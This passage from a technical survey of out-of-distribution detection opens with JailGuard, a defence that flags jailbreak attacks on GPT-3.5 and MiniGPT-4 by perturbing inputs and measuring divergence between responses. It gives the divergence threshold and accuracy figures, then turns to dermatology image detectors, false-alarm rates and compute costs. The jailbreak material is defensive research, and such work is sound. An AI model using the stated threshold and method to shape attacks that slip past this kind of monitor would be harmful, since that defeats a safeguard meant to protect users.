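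 D(Qᵢ ‖ Qⱼ) = Σₖ Qᵢ(k) · log(Qᵢ(k)/Qⱼ(k))

5. If any divergence reaches a threshold, 0.02 for text sent to GPT-3.5, JailGuard reports an attack. It also does so if the model refuses every copy.

Suppose there are only three copies. For a harmless question, each pair of responses has a similarity of 0.95, and the largest divergence is about 0.001. For an attack, two copies still succeed and produce the same harmful text, while the third gets a refusal with a similarity of 0.2 to the others. The largest divergence is then about 1.14.

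JailGuard was 86.1% accurate on text and 82.9% accurate on images in tests with 15 kinds of attack on GPT-3.5 and MiniGPT-4, which are now several generations old. Its accuracy on harmless prompts alone was above 80%, so it could still raise a false alarm on nearly one in five of them.

Generating eight additional responses takes far longer than a gradient step on a small classifier, because a language model may take seconds to write each one. Four copies did almost as well as eight, with half as many responses to generate. The method needs no gradients, but its settings still have to be tuned. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues chose them for each model using the same 15 kinds of attack, and they warn that performance may not hold on other kinds.

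### Skin images from a different kind of camera

*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology Using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning* (Kim, Tadesse and colleagues, 2021) reports an applied case where altering the input helped a great deal. The classifier recognises skin diseases in images taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument. One set of anomalies contained pictures from ordinary cameras and phones, and the other contained images of two diseases missing from the training data.

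Subset scanning looks for a group of units in a hidden layer that are unusually active together. For each unit, it computes the share of normal pictures that produce at least as high an activation as the new picture. A smaller share is more surprising, and the scan finds the group of units whose shares are the most surprising together. Sorting the units first reduces the number of checks for a layer with N units from 2ᴺ to at most N.

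Before scanning, Kim and colleagues altered the pictures with ODIN's formula but with a much larger ε of 0.2. The table gives AUROCs.

| Detector | Ordinary cameras | Dermatofibroma | Vascular lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 74.4 | 80.9 | 73.2 |
| ODIN | 74.5 | 72.3 | 65.3 |
| Scan of first layer, no step | 41.6 | 50.9 | 62.5 |
| Scan of first layer, with step | 85.4 | 47.6 | 39.8 |
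| Scan of eight layers, with step | 91.0 | 47.6 | 40.4 |

The two rows for the first layer differ only in preprocessing, which raised the score from useless to good for pictures from ordinary cameras but lowered it to well below chance for vascular lesions. Kim and colleagues suggest that preprocessing blurs the details that distinguish one disease from another. A clinic that mainly needs to detect pictures from the wrong kind of camera could use this detector, but it would need another for new diseases.

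They describe the method as requiring no prior knowledge of the anomalies, but they chose the large ε because it reduced the softmax baseline's AUROC to 50% on both sets of anomalies, which they could learn only by testing on those anomalies. They also found that most of the methods detected anomalies more easily on dark skin than on light skin, perhaps because the training data contain so few pictures of dark skin. If so, the detector may also reject more normal pictures from patients with dark skin, though they did not test this.

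### False alarms with any score

At a 95% TPR, the detector rejects 5% of normal inputs by definition. At 30 frames a second, 100,000 normal pictures arrive in less than an hour and trigger 5,000 false alarms, whether the detector uses ODIN, the Gram detector or the softmax baseline. A better score catches more anomalies but doesn't reduce the number of false alarms. If 100 anomalies arrive among the normal pictures and the detector catches 90 of them, it raises 5,090 alarms, of which fewer than 2% are real.

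The operator can accept 99% of normal pictures instead, which cuts the false alarms to 1,000 but lets more anomalies through. A better score loses fewer anomalies when the threshold moves.

The 5% false alarm rate is an average across classes. Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that a single threshold rejects some classes much more often than others. If a detector rejects 2% of dogs and 8% of trucks, the average is 5% when both are equally common, but 6.8% when trucks make up four fifths of the pictures. An attacker could raise the rate by sending many pictures from a class that is often rejected. Guarrera and colleagues set a separate threshold for each predicted class, which keeps the rate near 5% when the mix changes. This works with many scores and needs no access to hidden layers, but it doesn't lower the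 average.

### Whether a classifier has the necessary information

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) objects to nearly all the detectors considered so far, with or without preprocessing, because a classifier learns only what separates its own classes. If a dog happens to have the features that distinguish trucks from cars, the classifier may confidently label it a truck.

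On this view, a score based on logits measures uncertainty about the label, and a score based on features measures distance from the training features. Neither measures the probability that the picture comes from a different distribution than the training data. For example, the classifier can be uncertain about a normal photograph that shows several objects but confident about an unfamiliar one.

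Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks and used dogs as the anomalies. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing, because the features of cats and dogs overlapped. They also trained a linear classifier on the features of both normal and unfamiliar ImageNet pictures, an advantage that no real detector has. It still could not fully separate the two, and they call the remaining error irreducible for any detector that uses those features. Keeping only the most useful directions improved the Mahalanobis detector by more than ten points on average, but the best directions for one kind of anomaly made it worse on others.

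"Irreducible" is too strong for what this experiment measured, because a linear classifier on the last hidden layer doesn't set a limit for nonlinear detectors or detectors that read earlier layers. The central point still holds. If the network has discarded the difference between a cat and a dog, a gradient computed through the same network can't restore it.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (July 2026) replies that its findings are complementary. It traces one severe failure to a benchmark that included a class from the training data among the anomalies. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. Some apparent detector failures are therefore benchmark errors that researchers can fix. The paper accepts that a gap remains between ordinary detectors and those that have seen the anomalies.

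Li and colleagues find no easy remedy. Adding an "anything else" class to the classifier works when its training examples resemble the anomalies that later arrive, so the developer still needs representative samples. Training on more data and more classes helps, but slowly. They also point out that the operator may want a correct answer instead of an alarm when a picture is noisy or comes from another hospital.

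### Where the extra time is affordable

For a clinic that analyses 200 images a day, ODIN would take six seconds a day longer than the softmax baseline, based on the times in the first table. For an archive of 100,000 images, the baseline takes 17 minutes, ODIN 67 minutes and five-step PRO about four and a half hours, so all three can run overnight.

In that kind of work, staff time costs more than running the network. If checking an alarm takes a minute, 5,000 false alarms take 83 hours. If the gradient step lets the operator accept 99% of normal pictures without missing more anomalies, false alarms fall to 1,000, which saves 67 hours of checking for less than an hour of computing. The saving depends on the step improving detection on that network, and the operator can confirm this only with some representative anomalies.

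The difference matters more at high volume. A service that receives 100 million pictures a day needs 12 processors running continuously for the baseline and 47 for ODIN. On a battery-powered device, energy use rises by the same ratio if Macêdo and colleagues' presumption is right. A device without a GPU may have the much larger slowdown they measured on a CPU.

A system processing live video can compromise by running ODIN on only every third frame. At 30 frames a second, three frames last 100 ms. Classifying all three takes 30 ms, and ODIN's additional passes on one of them take another 30 ms, so the system keeps up. But an anomaly may go unchecked for two frames, and the alarm comes 40 ms after the detector starts on the third. That delay may be acceptable for a camera that counts wildlife but too long for a vehicle that has to brake.
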